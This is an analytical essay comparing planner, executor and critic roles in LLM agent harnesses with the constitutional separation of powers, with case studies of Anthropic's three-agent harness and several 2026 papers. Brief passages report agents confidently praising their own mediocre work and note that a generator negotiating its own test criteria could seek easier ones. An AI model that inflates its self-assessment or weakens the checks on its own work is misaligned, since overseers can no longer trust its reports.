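# Planner, Executor and Critic Roles in LLM Agent Frameworks Compared with the Separation of Powers

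## Role splits in agent frameworks and the doctrine of separation of powers

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last. Since 2023, developers have often divided that work among several agents. In a common arrangement, a planner turns the goal into steps, an executor carries them out, and a critic judges the plan or the result. Executors are also called generators, builders or workers, and critics are also called evaluators, reviewers or verifiers. Some authors liken the three roles to a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. The comparison suggests that such a system offers some of the protection people hope to get from the separation of powers.

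Whether a role split separates powers depends on the difference between dividing work and dividing authority, which is not clear from the role names. Dividing work means giving different participants different parts of a task, while dividing authority means that no participant can bring about an outcome alone. A shop owner who hires a buyer, a cashier and a bookkeeper has divided the work but may still make every decision.

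### Models, tools and harnesses

A language model takes in and produces only text, so it needs tools to open a file or send an email. Tools are functions in ordinary software that the model can request by writing their name and inputs in an agreed format. *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), a post from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, describes a loop with three steps. The model proposes an action, the developer's code executes it, and the model responds to the result with either another request or an answer to the user.

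The middle step matters most for authority because a model's request takes effect only if the code around the model, called the harness, carries it out. The harness starts the models, passes messages between them, grants tools and ends the run. A framework is a reusable library for building harnesses. In a write-up of a talk by two employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI Engineer (2026) says the harness keeps a run going, saves its progress and determines whether the result works. When there are several roles, an orchestrator decides which one acts next and what it sees. The orchestrator can be another agent or a few lines of code.

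A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. All the information a role needs for its current task must fit inside it, including instructions, the user's request, tool results and earlier output. A fresh call starts with only what the harness supplies. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes the usual remedy, which is to keep the plan, a progress log and a set of rules in files on disk. Each iteration starts anew and reads enough of them to continue.

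A general model becomes a planner or a critic mostly through a role prompt, a standing instruction about which part to play. One of the prompts in BabyAGI, an early agent program, describes the model as a "task creation AI that uses the result of an execution agent". The model itself stays the same from role to role. A harness can send it a planning prompt, collect the plan, then call it again with a different prompt and the plan included.

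Two roles of this kind can differ in the text they receive and in the tools the harness grants them. The text affects what each role is likely to do, while the permissions determine its authority, meaning what it can bring about or block in the running system. Suppose a critic writes that the executor must not delete a certain folder. If the executor has a delete command and no code acts on the critic's verdict, the executor may still delete the folder. The critic then has influence, meaning an effect on what others choose to do, but no authority. It would have authority if the harness withheld the command until the critic approved. This kind of enforced stop is a gate, and no wording in a role prompt can create one.

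### How planning, acting and reviewing came apart

The split between planning and execution began inside a single answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was already known to make a model write out its reasoning, but on complex problems the steps can still be wrong. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, introduced a prompt that told the model to devise a plan first and then carry it out. This was a minimal division of work, because one model produced both parts in one continuous piece of text, with nothing between them that could have rejected the plan.

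BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima shared publicly in the same year, moved the plan from the model's answer to a separate task list. Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes a script that loops through task creation, execution and prioritisation, using a language model for reasoning and a database to store results for later retrieval. According to LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, each of these three steps is a separately prompted call, so one call could write the plan and another could read it. The tasks determined what the execution call did, and its results were used in the next round of task creation.

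The design that LangChain published in 2024 drew loosely on both. Its planner writes a plan of several steps, and its executors each receive the user's request plus one step and call tools to complete it. The harness then calls the model again with a re-planning prompt, and the model either finishes with a response or writes a follow-up plan. This gives the planning side control over when to stop and limits each executor to part of the job, but no component can reject the planner's decisions.

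*Reflexion* (2023) separates acting from reviewing, using three components. An Actor generates text and actions, and an Evaluator scores them. A Self-Reflection component uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a short verbal lesson, which it stores in memory for the next try. The loop runs until the Evaluator judges the attempt correct. Unlike the planners above, the Actor therefore depends on another component to decide whether work continues. This gives the Evaluator limited authority over when the loop ends, but the Actor may already have acted by the time a score arrives.

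*Reflexion* describes three distinct models, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as one language model under different prompts. The two accounts are compatible if *Reflexion* uses "model" to mean a role. The difference hardly matters for getting the work done, but it matters a good deal if the Evaluator is supposed to catch the Actor's mistakes, because a shared model may bring shared blind spots. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses the pattern. An evaluator scores the history after each action, a score of zero triggers a written reflection, and the memory keeps at most three reflections. Self-Refine, a 2023 method by Madaan and colleagues, explicitly uses a single model to draft an answer, comment on the draft and revise it.

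Other projects of 2023 gave the roles job titles. CAMEL paired a simulated user who issues instructions with an assistant who follows them. Microsoft's AutoGen offered developers a general library for agents that converse with one another. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitated software companies. MetaGPT had product managers, architects and engineers, while ChatDev had a chief executive, programmers, reviewers and testers. Firms divide labour to produce more, and their departments normally answer to the same management, so a borrowed organisation chart is weak evidence that the designers meant the roles to check one another. An agent called "chief executive" has only the permissions the harness gives it, and it may have none.

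### Why engineers split roles

Long jobs are one reason to split work among agents. An Anthropic engineering post on harness design reports that models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills, and that some begin to wrap up early as they approach its perceived limit, which the post calls "context anxiety". A harness can respond by clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this behaviour so strongly that summarising the earlier conversation was not enough. The behaviour had largely gone in Opus 4.5, and the engineer dropped the resets. The post concludes that each component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

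Speed and cost are the next reasons to split roles, though the evidence is mixed. A large model can write the plan and leave its execution to smaller, cheaper models, so the expensive model runs less often. LangChain also cites a claimed speed-up of 3.6 times for LLMCompiler, a design whose planner marks which tasks depend on which, so that the harness can run independent tasks at the same time. But LangChain's post announces its own versions of these designs and contains no measurements by LangChain. Adding a critic can raise costs. When Anthropic compared two harnesses on the same one-sentence request, the one with a planner, a generator and an evaluator cost over 20 times as much as the single agent, though the engineer judged its result far better. Cost is therefore a reason to separate planning from cheap execution, but a poor reason to add a critic.

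Specialisation is a third motive. A planner that must set out every step has to consider the whole task, whereas an agent choosing one action at a time may never do so. An executor that receives only its own step has less irrelevant text in its input. Neither benefit requires the roles to use different models or have different permissions.

Another problem is poor self-assessment, which comes closest to a constitutional concern. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human would find it plainly mediocre, especially in areas such as visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. A separate evaluator was still lenient, since it was also a language model and tended to rate language model output generously, but developers could tune it to be sceptical much more easily than they could make a generator critical of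 its own work. A critic also needs something to judge by. *Re-ReST* (2024) notes that *Reflexion*-style methods can fail when good feedback from the environment is hard to obtain while the agent is running. A second opinion based on the same text, without test results or a running program to inspect, may add little.

All four are reasons for dividing work. They would disappear if a single model were coherent, cheap and focused and judged its own output accurately, and an engineer with such a model would be right to merge the roles. The constitutional argument is about a ruler's abuse of power rather than lack of ability, so a more capable king would make separation more urgent.

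### Montesquieu and Madison

The classic statement of the doctrine is *Of the Constitution of England*, Book XI, chapter 6 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) by the French political philosopher Montesquieu. He distinguishes the power to enact laws, the power to conduct war, diplomacy and public security, and the power to punish crimes and settle disputes. He argues that combining these powers threatens liberty, which he defines as the peace of mind a person has when confident of being safe from others. If one body both makes and executes the laws, it may make tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. If the judge is also the legislator, the subject faces arbitrary control. If the judge is also the executive, he may behave like an oppressor. Montesquieu's premise, stated slightly earlier in the book and reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Constitution 101 Resources*,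 is that anyone with power is apt to abuse it, so "power should be a check to power".

Montesquieu's chapter discusses the Venetian republic, a case that bears directly on agent systems but that summaries of the doctrine often leave out. Venice had separate bodies to legislate, execute and judge. Montesquieu grants that they tempered each other to a degree, but he objects that their members all came from the same body of nobles, which made them "almost one and the same power". Three role prompts sent to one model seem to resemble this arrangement. How closely they resemble it depends on how often the roles make mistakes on the same tasks, which should be measured rather than assumed.

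The other is a distinction between resolving and rejecting. To resolve is to ordain something by one's own authority, or to amend what others have ordained. To reject is to annul what another has resolved. Montesquieu lets the executive reject laws, since otherwise the legislature would soon strip it of its powers, but he thinks liberty would be lost if the executive could also resolve them. He deliberately gives the legislature no matching right to halt the executive, only a right to examine how it has carried out the laws. He adds that someone with a veto who approves a measure is only declaring that he will not use the veto. By the same reasoning, a critic agent's approval has force only if its rejection would have stopped the work, and many critics have no such power.

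Forty years later, opponents of the proposed United States Constitution said it violated the maxim because it let the branches interfere with each other. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 47*, accepted the maxim but disputed their reading of it. He agreed that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny". But the British constitution, which Montesquieu had taken as his model, mixed the powers of its branches. The king appointed the judges and made treaties that had the force of law, and one house of the legislature tried impeachments. Madison concluded that Montesquieu could not have meant that departments should have no "partial agency" in, or control over, each other's acts. On his reading, the maxim is violated only when the same hands hold the whole power of more than one department.

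He then went through the American states and found none that had kept the departments absolutely apart. Maryland's constitution declared that they should be forever separate, and let the legislature appoint the head of the executive. Madison did not offer these as models. Some states, he conceded, had mixed the powers too far, and none had made competent provision for maintaining in practice the separation that it had drawn on paper. (How to maintain it is the question that opens Publius, in *The Federalist 51*, a week later, where Madison argues from rival ambitions.)

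Madison's reading makes it easier for agent systems to fit the comparison. A critic that suggests edits, or an executor that adjusts a step of the plan, need not count against it. An executor that can also accept its own work weakens the comparison, because that executor holds the whole of two functions.

### The pure doctrine and checks and balances

The word "power" is ambiguous throughout this literature. Vile (1998), in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, counts at least five uses of it: the ability to get one's way by force or persuasion, the legal authority to do certain acts, a function of government, the agency that performs the function, and the people who staff the agency. The word "role" is similarly ambiguous when applied to agents. "The critic" may refer to a prompt, a job, a running process or a permission, and evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others.

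To get a fixed point, Vile, a historian of constitutional thought, formulates what he calls the pure doctrine. It has the following parts:

- Government consists of three agencies: a legislature, an executive and a judiciary.
- To each agency there corresponds a function, and each must keep to its own and leave the others' alone.
- The agencies consist of different persons, and nobody belongs to more than one.
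- Each branch will then act as a check on the others, and no single group can control the whole machinery of the state.

Vile uses this extreme form of the doctrine as a standard for comparison. Few writers have held it, and governments have put it into practice even more rarely. Partial versions also count as separation of powers, as in parliamentary systems, where some people sit in both the legislature and the executive (constitutional lawyers call this a fusion of powers).

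The last part of the pure doctrine is its weak point because it assumes that separate bodies with separate functions will restrain one another simply by existing. If one branch encroaches on another, the others have no means of response, because any response would itself be interference. Historically, the theory of checks and balances addressed this problem. It keeps the basic division but gives each branch some direct control over the others through a limited share in their functions, such as an executive veto over legislation or a legislative power to impeach.

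Kavanagh, a scholar of constitutional law, stresses that checks involve a degree of interference between branches, and cites Geoffrey Marshall's remark that it is unclear whether they belong to the separation of powers or depart from it. *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (Waldron, 2013) avoids this question by listing separate principles. Separation of powers keeps the functions of government apart from one another. Division of power is meant to keep any one person or group from holding too much political power. Checks and balances require that one body ordinarily concur in the actions of another. A state can satisfy one of these principles without satisfying the others. Ministries with distinct jobs under an absolute ruler have separate functions but no checks. If two identical chambers must both pass every law, they check each other but perform the same function. Agent systems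 can also satisfy one principle without the others, and a diagram with three boxes could depict any of these arrangements.

Waldron also gives a reason to value separate functions even where they block nothing. He finds Montesquieu's own justifications mostly tautological and bases part of his case on what he calls articulated governance. Before the state acts against a person, it must lay down a general rule and then determine, in a judicial proceeding, that the person's conduct falls under it. Waldron argues that exercising power in this order treats people with more respect. Plan, act and review also form a sequence, and a written plan at least gives an outsider something to inspect. But the parallel is loose, because Waldron is concerned with people subject to the state's power, and an agent pipeline that builds a web page has nobody in that position. His argument would be more relevant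 to agents that decide on benefits or close accounts.

### Four tests

The texts yield four questions to put to any system that assigns planning, execution and review to different agents.

1. **Distinct functions.** Do the roles perform different kinds of act, or the same act under different labels? What each role receives and produces will usually answer this. A system can pass on division of work alone, as *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* nearly does with one prompt.
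2. **Confinement.** Does anything hold each role to its own function? An instruction to stay in role has influence. A tool that the harness withholds sets a limit. Following Madison, some overlap is acceptable, and the test fails where one participant holds the whole of two functions.
3. **Independent office-holders.** Are the participants different in a way that matters, or are they Venetian magistrates? Separate calls to one model, with the same context, satisfy Vile's separation of agencies and probably not his separation of persons. Different models, different evidence and different people in charge of the instructions would each count for something.
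4. **Blocking.** Can each role stop another, through a gate that the harness enforces? Montesquieu's line between rejecting and resolving applies here, since a critic that can send work back holds less than one that can rewrite it, and a critic whose objections the executor may ignore holds no authority at all.

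## One three-role system from prompt to finished program

Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a system that turns a request of one to four sentences into a web application over several hours. He is a member of Anthropic's Labs team, and his post is the source of the Anthropic findings on context anxiety and self-praise in the previous section. His system has a planner, a generator that does the executor's job and an evaluator that does the critic's. In the first version, all three ran on Claude Opus 4.5. He took the idea of setting an evaluator against a generator from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. He designed the system to produce better software, not to fit this comparison, and he makes no claim to have separated powers.

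### The planner's specification

Rajasekaran's main example began with a one-sentence request for a 2D retro game maker with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images of characters and objects), character behaviours and a mode for playing the result. The planner turned this into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten bounded chunks of work called sprints. It added sound effects and music, sprite animation, an AI-assisted level designer and a way to export games with shareable links. In the excerpt Rajasekaran reproduces, the planner names the product RetroForge and includes user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants to do and why, such as duplicating an old project as the starting point for a new game.

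The planner described the product in detail and the code only in general terms. Rajasekaran had told it to stick to product context and high-level design, because a wrong technical decision at this stage would affect everything that followed. He had also told it to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to add AI features, so the AI level designer came more from his standing instructions than from the user's request.

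These instructions give the planner a lot of influence over what the others build, but it acts only at the start. According to AI Engineer, the harness regularly inserts the original specification into the generator's and evaluator's sessions, and the planner does not keep rewriting it. If the other two misread the specification, the planner has no chance to correct the mistake.

### Agreeing on what counts as done

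The specification left out the technical detail, so Rajasekaran had the generator and the evaluator work together to turn requirements like "a user can edit levels" into testable statements. Before writing any code for a sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator checked the proposal for excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. They exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. One required that dragging the rectangle tool fill the whole area with the chosen tile.

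Rajasekaran does not say what would have happened if the two had never agreed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice*, describe a system called buddyMe that also uses sprint contracts and has an explicit answer. Its harness approves a plan that the evaluator scores at 0.8 or higher out of 1. After three rounds without approval, it adopts the generator's latest plan anyway. This happened in one of five trial tasks, where the plan for a dashboard had reached only 0.78. The buddyMe evaluator can therefore delay a plan and argue for changes, but it cannot refuse one. (Five tasks say little about how often such deadlocks occur, and the paper's claim that 80 per cent of plans passed in the first round does not match its own table, which shows three out of five.)

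### The evaluator at work

Once the generator had built a sprint and checked its own work, the evaluator opened the running application. It used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the program as a user would, and also tested the server and the state of the database. It then graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If the sprint scored below the threshold on any criterion, it failed, and the generator received a detailed report of what had gone wrong.

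The reports were specific enough to act on. The rectangle tool, for example, placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag. The delete key failed on some objects because the code required two conditions and a click met only one. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. According to AI Engineer, this last kind of fault had passed the unit tests, which check pieces of code in isolation. The evaluator found it by using different evidence from what the generator's tests provided.

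In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but then concluded that they were minor and approved work it could have failed. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that differed from his own and rewrote its prompt, repeating this for several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. The final version still overlooked small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

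### What the comparison shows

Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent running on the same model. That run took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three-role harness took six hours and cost $200. The solo agent's program looked plausible, but when he tried to play a game with it, characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to input. In the harness's version he could move his character and play, although the character sank into a platform and he got stuck at a wall too high to jump.

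*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites these figures as part of its evidence that the harness changes what a fixed model can accomplish. The comparison gives some support to that claim, but much less to the claim that separate roles made the difference, because there was one run on each side and the person who built the harness judged both. The harness also had 18 times as long, spent about 22 times as much and worked from a far more ambitious specification. A solo agent with the same budget, or with the 16-feature specification, might have closed much of the gap.

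Rajasekaran's earlier experiment with web page design gives another reason for caution. He put the grading criteria into the prompts of both the generator and the evaluator. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the first pages were noticeably better than pages made without those criteria. Some of the benefit therefore came from telling the generator what good work looks like, which does not require a second agent. The evaluator's scores also matched his taste imperfectly, since they generally rose from round to round but he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

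*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested a similar loop of planner, executor and tester on 45 game-building tasks, and compared it with the same coding agent, on the same model, told to keep working alone for the same number of passes. After three passes, the solo agent averaged 58.24 out of 100 and the three-role loop averaged 71.52. The loop used about a third more tokens, the units of text that models process. But two passes of the loop scored 64.84, higher than three solo passes, and used fewer tokens. Neither system saw its benchmark scores while working.

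Part of the gain came from the tester's reports. The average fell by 6.28 points when the planner wrote its later plans without them. This is good evidence for dividing the work into planning, building and testing, but it does not show whether the tester has to be a separate agent, because Yan and colleagues report no variant in which the executor wrote the test report on its own program.

### Removing parts for a better model

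The game-maker harness worked, but it was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran wanted to know which parts were unnecessary. He first cut it back radically, but the reduced version failed to match the original, and he could not tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time. While he was doing this, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for longer.

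He removed the sprints and the grading of each one. He kept the planner because without it the generator began building straight from the request and produced a program with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, but ran it only after a build had finished. Opus 4.5 had been working near the limit of its ability, and the evaluator caught meaningful faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks reliably alone, and for those Anthropic's post calls the evaluator "unnecessary overhead". The evaluator still helped on parts of a build that were at the limit of what the generator could do.

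The new version's test was a request for a browser-based music production program. The post describes the evaluator as making a single pass at the end of the run, but Rajasekaran's breakdown lists three evaluations, so "single pass" seems to mean one evaluation after each long build.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hr 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
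| Second build | 1 hr 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| **Total** | **3 hr 50 min** | **$124.70** |

The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8 per cent of the total. The two builds that followed the first verdict cost $42.77, about a third. Most of the expense that the critic added in this run therefore came from acting on its findings.

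The evaluator first reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, although the specification required both. In its second evaluation, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The evaluator could not hear, so it could confirm that the program's built-in agent had created a melody but could not judge whether the melody was good. The people who listened thought the music was poor.

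Rajasekaran reports no solo run of the music program and gives no figures for the tasks on which the evaluator had become overhead. He bases his conclusion about those tasks on his experience of many builds. Keeping the evaluator where the generator makes mistakes that the evaluator can catch is a sensible engineering rule. But under this rule, the evaluator only makes up for the generator's lack of skill, which was never the reason for constitutional checks.

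### Applying the four tests

The system separates functions well. One role writes a specification, another writes code and the third operates the finished program and grades it. The roles overlap in the sprint contract, where much of the detailed rule-making happens, because the generator writes the first draft. The generator also assesses its own work before handing it over. Madison would not have objected to either overlap, because in the sprint version the generator could not approve its own sprint and so did not fully control two functions.

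Confinement is harder to assess because Rajasekaran lists the tools he gave each role, such as browser control for the evaluator, but does not say whether he withheld any. If the evaluator could edit the program's code, only its prompt kept it from repairing the work it was supposed to judge. Yan and colleagues' harness enforces this limit in ordinary code. Only the executor can change the program, and the tester receives a frozen copy that it can run and inspect but not edit.

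The evidence on independence is mixed. The generator and evaluator had separate contexts and prompts, and the evaluator gathered its own evidence from the running program. The team tried showing the evaluator the generator's working record but decided against it because, according to AI Engineer, the generator's mistaken confidence can carry over to the evaluator. Wang and colleagues report a similar effect in buddyMe. When the executor and evaluator shared one connection to a model, the evaluator's scores averaged 0.12 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, though they do not say how many tasks the average covers.

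However, the same model played every role in Rajasekaran's first version, and the same person wrote every prompt. He used worked examples to match the evaluator's judgement to his preferences, and rewrote its instructions when he disagreed with its verdicts. That is the right way to debug a quality checker, but it makes the evaluator more like his deputy than a judge. His changes made it stricter with the generator, but the same access would have let him make it more lenient or remove it.

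The system comes closest to dividing authority in the evaluator's power to block work. Each sprint had to pass the evaluator, and one score below a threshold was enough to fail it. Rajasekaran does not say whether program code kept the generator from moving on after a failure, or what happened if a sprint kept failing. The evaluator could decide only whether a piece of work was finished. It could not stop the generator from doing anything while it was building, and the planner could block nothing. Even so, this evaluator had more authority than the tester in *Harness-of-Harness*, which has no veto because the program runs a fixed number of loops and returns the last version whatever the final test report contains. *Harness-of-Harness* does, however, enforce the limits on each role, which Rajasekaran leaves unclear in his system.

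The sprint contract weakens the evaluator's veto in one respect, because the evaluator had to agree its test criteria with the generator, the agent it was about to judge. This gave the generator an incentive to seek fewer criteria. The evaluator seems to have insisted on a demanding standard, since the level editor had 27 criteria, and the generator had no say in the thresholds for functionality or code quality. But a more compliant evaluator could have agreed to easy criteria, and every sprint would then have passed even if the evaluator applied them strictly.

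Anthropic later built a similar evaluator into a product but left out the negotiation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces the "outcomes" feature, in which the developer, rather than the agent under review, sets the standard by writing a rubric that describes success. A separate grader applies the rubric in its own context window and reports which criteria the work has met. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the agent receives that report for its next attempt.

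## How far a plan binds the executor

A plan gives the planner authority over the executor only where the harness enforces it. In many systems, the harness passes each step to the executor as text and runs whatever tool calls the executor returns. How closely the work follows the plan then depends on how the executor's model responds to that text.

### The loop step by step

LangChain illustrates planning with a request for the statistics of the quarterbacks in this year's Super Bowl. In a plan-and-execute loop, the work would go roughly like this:

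1. The harness sends the request to the planner, which returns a list of steps: find out which teams are playing, find each team's quarterback, look up each quarterback's statistics.
2. The harness passes the first step to the executor, together with the original request.
3. The executor chooses a tool, here a search engine, and writes a query. The harness runs the search and returns the result (the observation). The executor may search several more times before it gives an answer for the step.
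4. The harness records that answer and calls the planner again. The planner keeps the remaining steps, replaces them or ends the run with a final answer.

In pseudocode:

```
plan = planner(goal)
log = []
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    step = next unfinished step in plan
    result = executor(goal, step)     # a model picks tools, the harness runs them
    add (step, result) to log
    reply = planner(goal, plan, log)
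    if reply is a final answer: return reply
    plan = reply                      # the old plan kept, or a new one
return failure
```

This version calls the planner after every step, while LangChain's calls it again only after the executors have finished. The pseudocode never checks whether the executor did what the step specified. The executor could try to answer the whole question during the first step, or search for something else, and the loop would continue.

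LangChain also describes a stricter design called ReWOO. Its planner writes out every tool call in advance, using placeholders such as #E1 for results it does not have yet. Ordinary code then runs the calls in order and fills in the placeholders. Some calls go to a language model, but only with a narrow question, such as who plays quarterback for the first team in a search result. The worker has nothing to choose, so it cannot depart from the plan or adapt to what it finds. If the first search returned last year's teams, the remaining steps would look up the wrong players.

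### Plans that are only text

Many developers write a plan themselves and put it in the agent's standing instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such a plan "advisory" and measure how closely agents follow it. They examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that fixes reported software bugs, across four models. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change.

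Devstral-small followed the plan's phases in order but added its own actions. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test, mostly on easier bugs. When Liu and colleagues reordered the plan to put the code change before the reproducing test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first.

Yet the text clearly had influence. All four models repaired fewer bugs when Liu and colleagues removed the plan, and repeating it every five steps improved their success. Some departures were also sensible. Each model repaired a few bugs only when it had no plan, and in the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproducing test and then to keep changing the code to satisfy it. A harness that enforced the plan would have enforced that mistake as well. (None of the four models was among the strongest available when the study appeared, so current ones may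 follow plans more closely.)

SWE-agent's plan came from its developers. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested whether agents keep to plans they have written themselves. They ran three models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). In the condition most relevant here, the model wrote a plan and then received it as context while it acted one step at a time. A rule-based checker compared the actions with the plan and passed a run only if the agent had carried out every checkable step in the stated order, though it could do other things in between.

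| Runs that kept the plan's structure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

(The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1. The text also gives different figures for WebArena from those in the table.)

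On ALFWorld, agents followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. The exact rates are uncertain because it is often unclear, even to a careful reader, whether an agent followed its plan. When two people judged 100 ALFWorld runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

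The same model normally wrote the plan and carried it out, so these departures show a model failing to follow its own plan, not one role overriding another. They still give reason to doubt that a written plan will restrain an executor, since there is no obvious reason to expect a model that departs from its own plan to follow another planner's more closely.

### Plans that the harness enforces

Oota and colleagues then moved the plan's structure into code. The model selects which of four kinds of plan a task needs, and ordinary code routes the task to a matching executor. A predefined plan runs from start to finish without revision, while a sequential plan can be revised after each step. In a hierarchical plan, an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals for separate workers. A search plan consists of several plans, which the harness tries one by one before a judge model picks the best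 result.

The code now hands out the steps, which guarantees their order but nothing else. Oota and colleagues did not check the order. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, the predefined executor completed every planned step within its budget in only 58.7 per cent of tasks. The sequential executor completed all of its steps every time, but this is less impressive because the system could rewrite the remaining steps during the task.

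DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48 per cent when the plan was given as text to 92 per cent when it was enforced. However, the 92 per cent comes from using the search executor on every task, which gives the agent several attempts at each one. A fairer test uses whichever kind of plan the model declared. In that test, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48.0 to 72.1 per cent on ALFWorld and from 36.0 to 41.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but fell from 47.2 to 46.0 per cent on WebArena. Even the ALFWorld gain may not come entirely from holding the agent to its plan, since some of the executors also add replanning or extra workers.

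### Tests written by the planner

A harness can also let the executor choose its method and then check its output. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, VeriMAP. Its planner divides a task into subtasks and records which ones need the results of others. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and supplies tests that the output must pass. Some tests are short Python programs, which might check that an answer is a number and satisfies an equation. Others are written criteria for a language model to judge, such as whether a summary mentions the criminal charges in a news story.

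The executor receives its own instruction and the outputs of earlier subtasks, but does not see the overall goal unless the planner passes on the user's raw request through a field in its format. Xu and colleagues wanted to keep each job small enough for a cheaper model. This arrangement also gives the executor little basis for reinterpreting the goal.

Ordinary code, which Xu and colleagues call the coordinator, runs each subtask in turn. If an output fails even one test, the coordinator returns it to the executor with an explanation. After three failed attempts it sends the record to the planner, which writes a new plan, and the work starts again from the top. By default, the system gives up after five rounds of this. (The published pseudocode sets its counter back to zero at every restart, so as printed it would never give up. This is presumably a slip.)

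One of the mathematics problems shows what such a test can catch. The task was to decide whether some value of *x* is never a solution of (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0, whatever the value of *a*. The executor solved for *a*, found that the denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, and offered both values. But at −2 the numerator is also zero, so the equation holds for every *a*, and only 2 is correct. A Python test in VeriMAP's plan caught the error, and the executor then corrected it. In a comparison system, a general reviewer that was given only the subtask's instruction missed the same mistake.

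VeriMAP solved 41.2 per cent of the whole set of Olympiad problems, and the comparison system solved 29.0 per cent. On a set of hard programming tasks, the figures were 40.5 and 28.4 per cent. Both systems used GPT-4.1 to plan and the much weaker GPT-4o mini to execute. GPT-4.1 alone solved 40.8 per cent of the Olympiad problems and 36.5 per cent of the programming tasks, so the tests mostly brought a weak executor up to the planner's level.

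The tests also missed many errors. On the Olympiad problems, Xu and colleagues report a 55.4 per cent rate of false positives, or wrong answers that passed. If this is a share of all problems, as the figures suggest, then nearly all of VeriMAP's wrong final answers had passed its planner's tests. On the hard programming tasks, the tests passed wrong work in 23 per cent of cases and rejected correct work in 22 per cent.

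VeriMAP nevertheless divides some authority as well as work. Its planner sets the tests in advance, and the harness keeps any output that fails them from reaching the next subtask. The executor cannot approve its own work or change the tests. After three failed attempts, however, the planner may write a new plan with different tests without needing approval.

### A stronger model in one role

VeriMAP has the usual combination of a strong planner and a cheap executor. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether this is the right choice by trying all 16 ways of assigning four models to the planner and executor roles on five benchmarks. Every team had the same prompts and tools, so the experiment varied the models' ability but not each role's authority.

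It mattered a great deal which model had which role. On software repair, a team with GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points more than the same money would have bought by mixing runs of the two single-model teams. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8.1 points less than that baseline. (The paper's introduction says that reversing a pair can cost 36 points, but its results section gives that figure for a different pair.)

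Jiang and colleagues also worked out how much each role contributed. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, they combined a small and a large version of the model Qwen3.5:

| | Small executor | Large executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Small planner** | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| **Large planner** | 20.0% | 57.3% |

The larger planner lowered accuracy by 8.7 points with the small executor and by 2.7 with the large one, an average effect of −5.7. The larger executor raised accuracy by 31.3 points with the small planner and by 37.3 with the large one, an average effect of +34.3. These averages are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors. On MedAgentBench, where the main difficulty is choosing the right query to a medical records system, the planner had the larger effect, at 29.0 points compared with 3.0 for the executor.

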